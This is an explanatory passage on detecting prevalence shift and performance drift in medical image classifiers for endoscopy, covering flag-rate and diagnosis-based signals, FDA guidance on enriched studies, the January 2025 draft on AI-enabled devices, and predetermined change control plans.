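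Dolin and colleagues propose testing first whether the data have changed, then whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance set in advance. If a hospital monitors positive predictive value, a fall in prevalence can trigger an alert even though the classifier is as accurate as before on images with the disease and on images without it. Tracking recall, the false-alarm rate and prevalence separately shows which one has changed.

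The share of images that a classifier flags is easy to monitor because it requires no labels. For a fairly common condition, this share changes noticeably with prevalence. If active colitis rose from 15% to 25% of images, a detector with 80% recall and 90% specificity would flag 27.5% of images instead of 20.5%. With about 130 independent images, this difference would equal two standard errors.

When a disease is rare, the share of images a classifier flags is too weak a signal of a change in prevalence. If neoplasia doubled from 1% to 2% of Barrett's images, the share flagged by IMSY's classifier would rise only from 27.3% to 27.9%, and the hospital would need about 20,000 images to detect the change by the same standard. It would need only about 900 to detect a rise in the false-alarm rate from 27% to 30%, which a change of endoscope might cause. A change in the number of flagged images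 is therefore more likely to mean that the appearance of the images has changed than that the disease has become more or less common.

Confirmed diagnoses are much better evidence of a change in prevalence. If a hospital expects 10 neoplastic images per 1,000, it would find 20 or more by chance only about 0.3% of the time, assuming the cases are independent. But biopsy results take time, and a rise in diagnoses doesn't always mean that more patients have the disease, because the classifier may help doctors find more neoplasia.

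### What the FDA advises

Testing radiology detection software in clinical practice may be impractical when a disease is very rare. In *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a non-binding guidance on such software, the FDA accepts studies enriched with diseased cases as a possible substitute. It recommends including a measure based on the ROC curve, such as AUROC, in the main analysis and reporting sensitivity and specificity alongside it. It advises against choosing the extra cases based on how well the software handles them.

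These measures don't depend on prevalence when software works alone, but the guidance is mainly about doctors using the software. According to the guidance, enrichment will probably change how doctors perform. People overlook rare targets more often than common ones, so a doctor's sensitivity may be lower in surveillance than in a study where half of the patients have cancer. Recalculating the predictive value with the formula above doesn't correct for this.

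The guidance doesn't cover endoscopy, but a broader draft from January 2025 applies to AI-enabled devices in general. In it, the FDA recommends that manufacturers:

- test on data from different sites than those used for development, for example at least three geographically diverse sites in the United States
- describe the mix of positive and negative cases and of disease severity
- explain how prevalence compares with that in the United States if they use foreign data
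- give confidence intervals for all performance estimates, and account for repeated observations of the same patient
- check that automatic quality control doesn't discard difficult cases.

The draft lists positive and negative predictive values among the measures that a device's labelling may report. If hospitals can choose between thresholds, the labelling should explain when each setting is appropriate and how users can tell which one is active. This could help a hospital with unusual class proportions if the manufacturer offers a suitable setting.

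The draft also covers monitoring. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, reports that the FDA expects manufacturers to have a strategy for detecting and addressing changes in performance, including those caused by shifts in patient populations and disease patterns. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

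Changing a device after approval can require another FDA review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, manufacturers of devices that received FDA premarket approval generally have to submit a supplement for each change. They don't need a supplement for changes covered by a "predetermined change control plan", if the device remains safe and effective. A manufacturer that expects hospitals to need different thresholds could try to include the method for setting them in such a plan.
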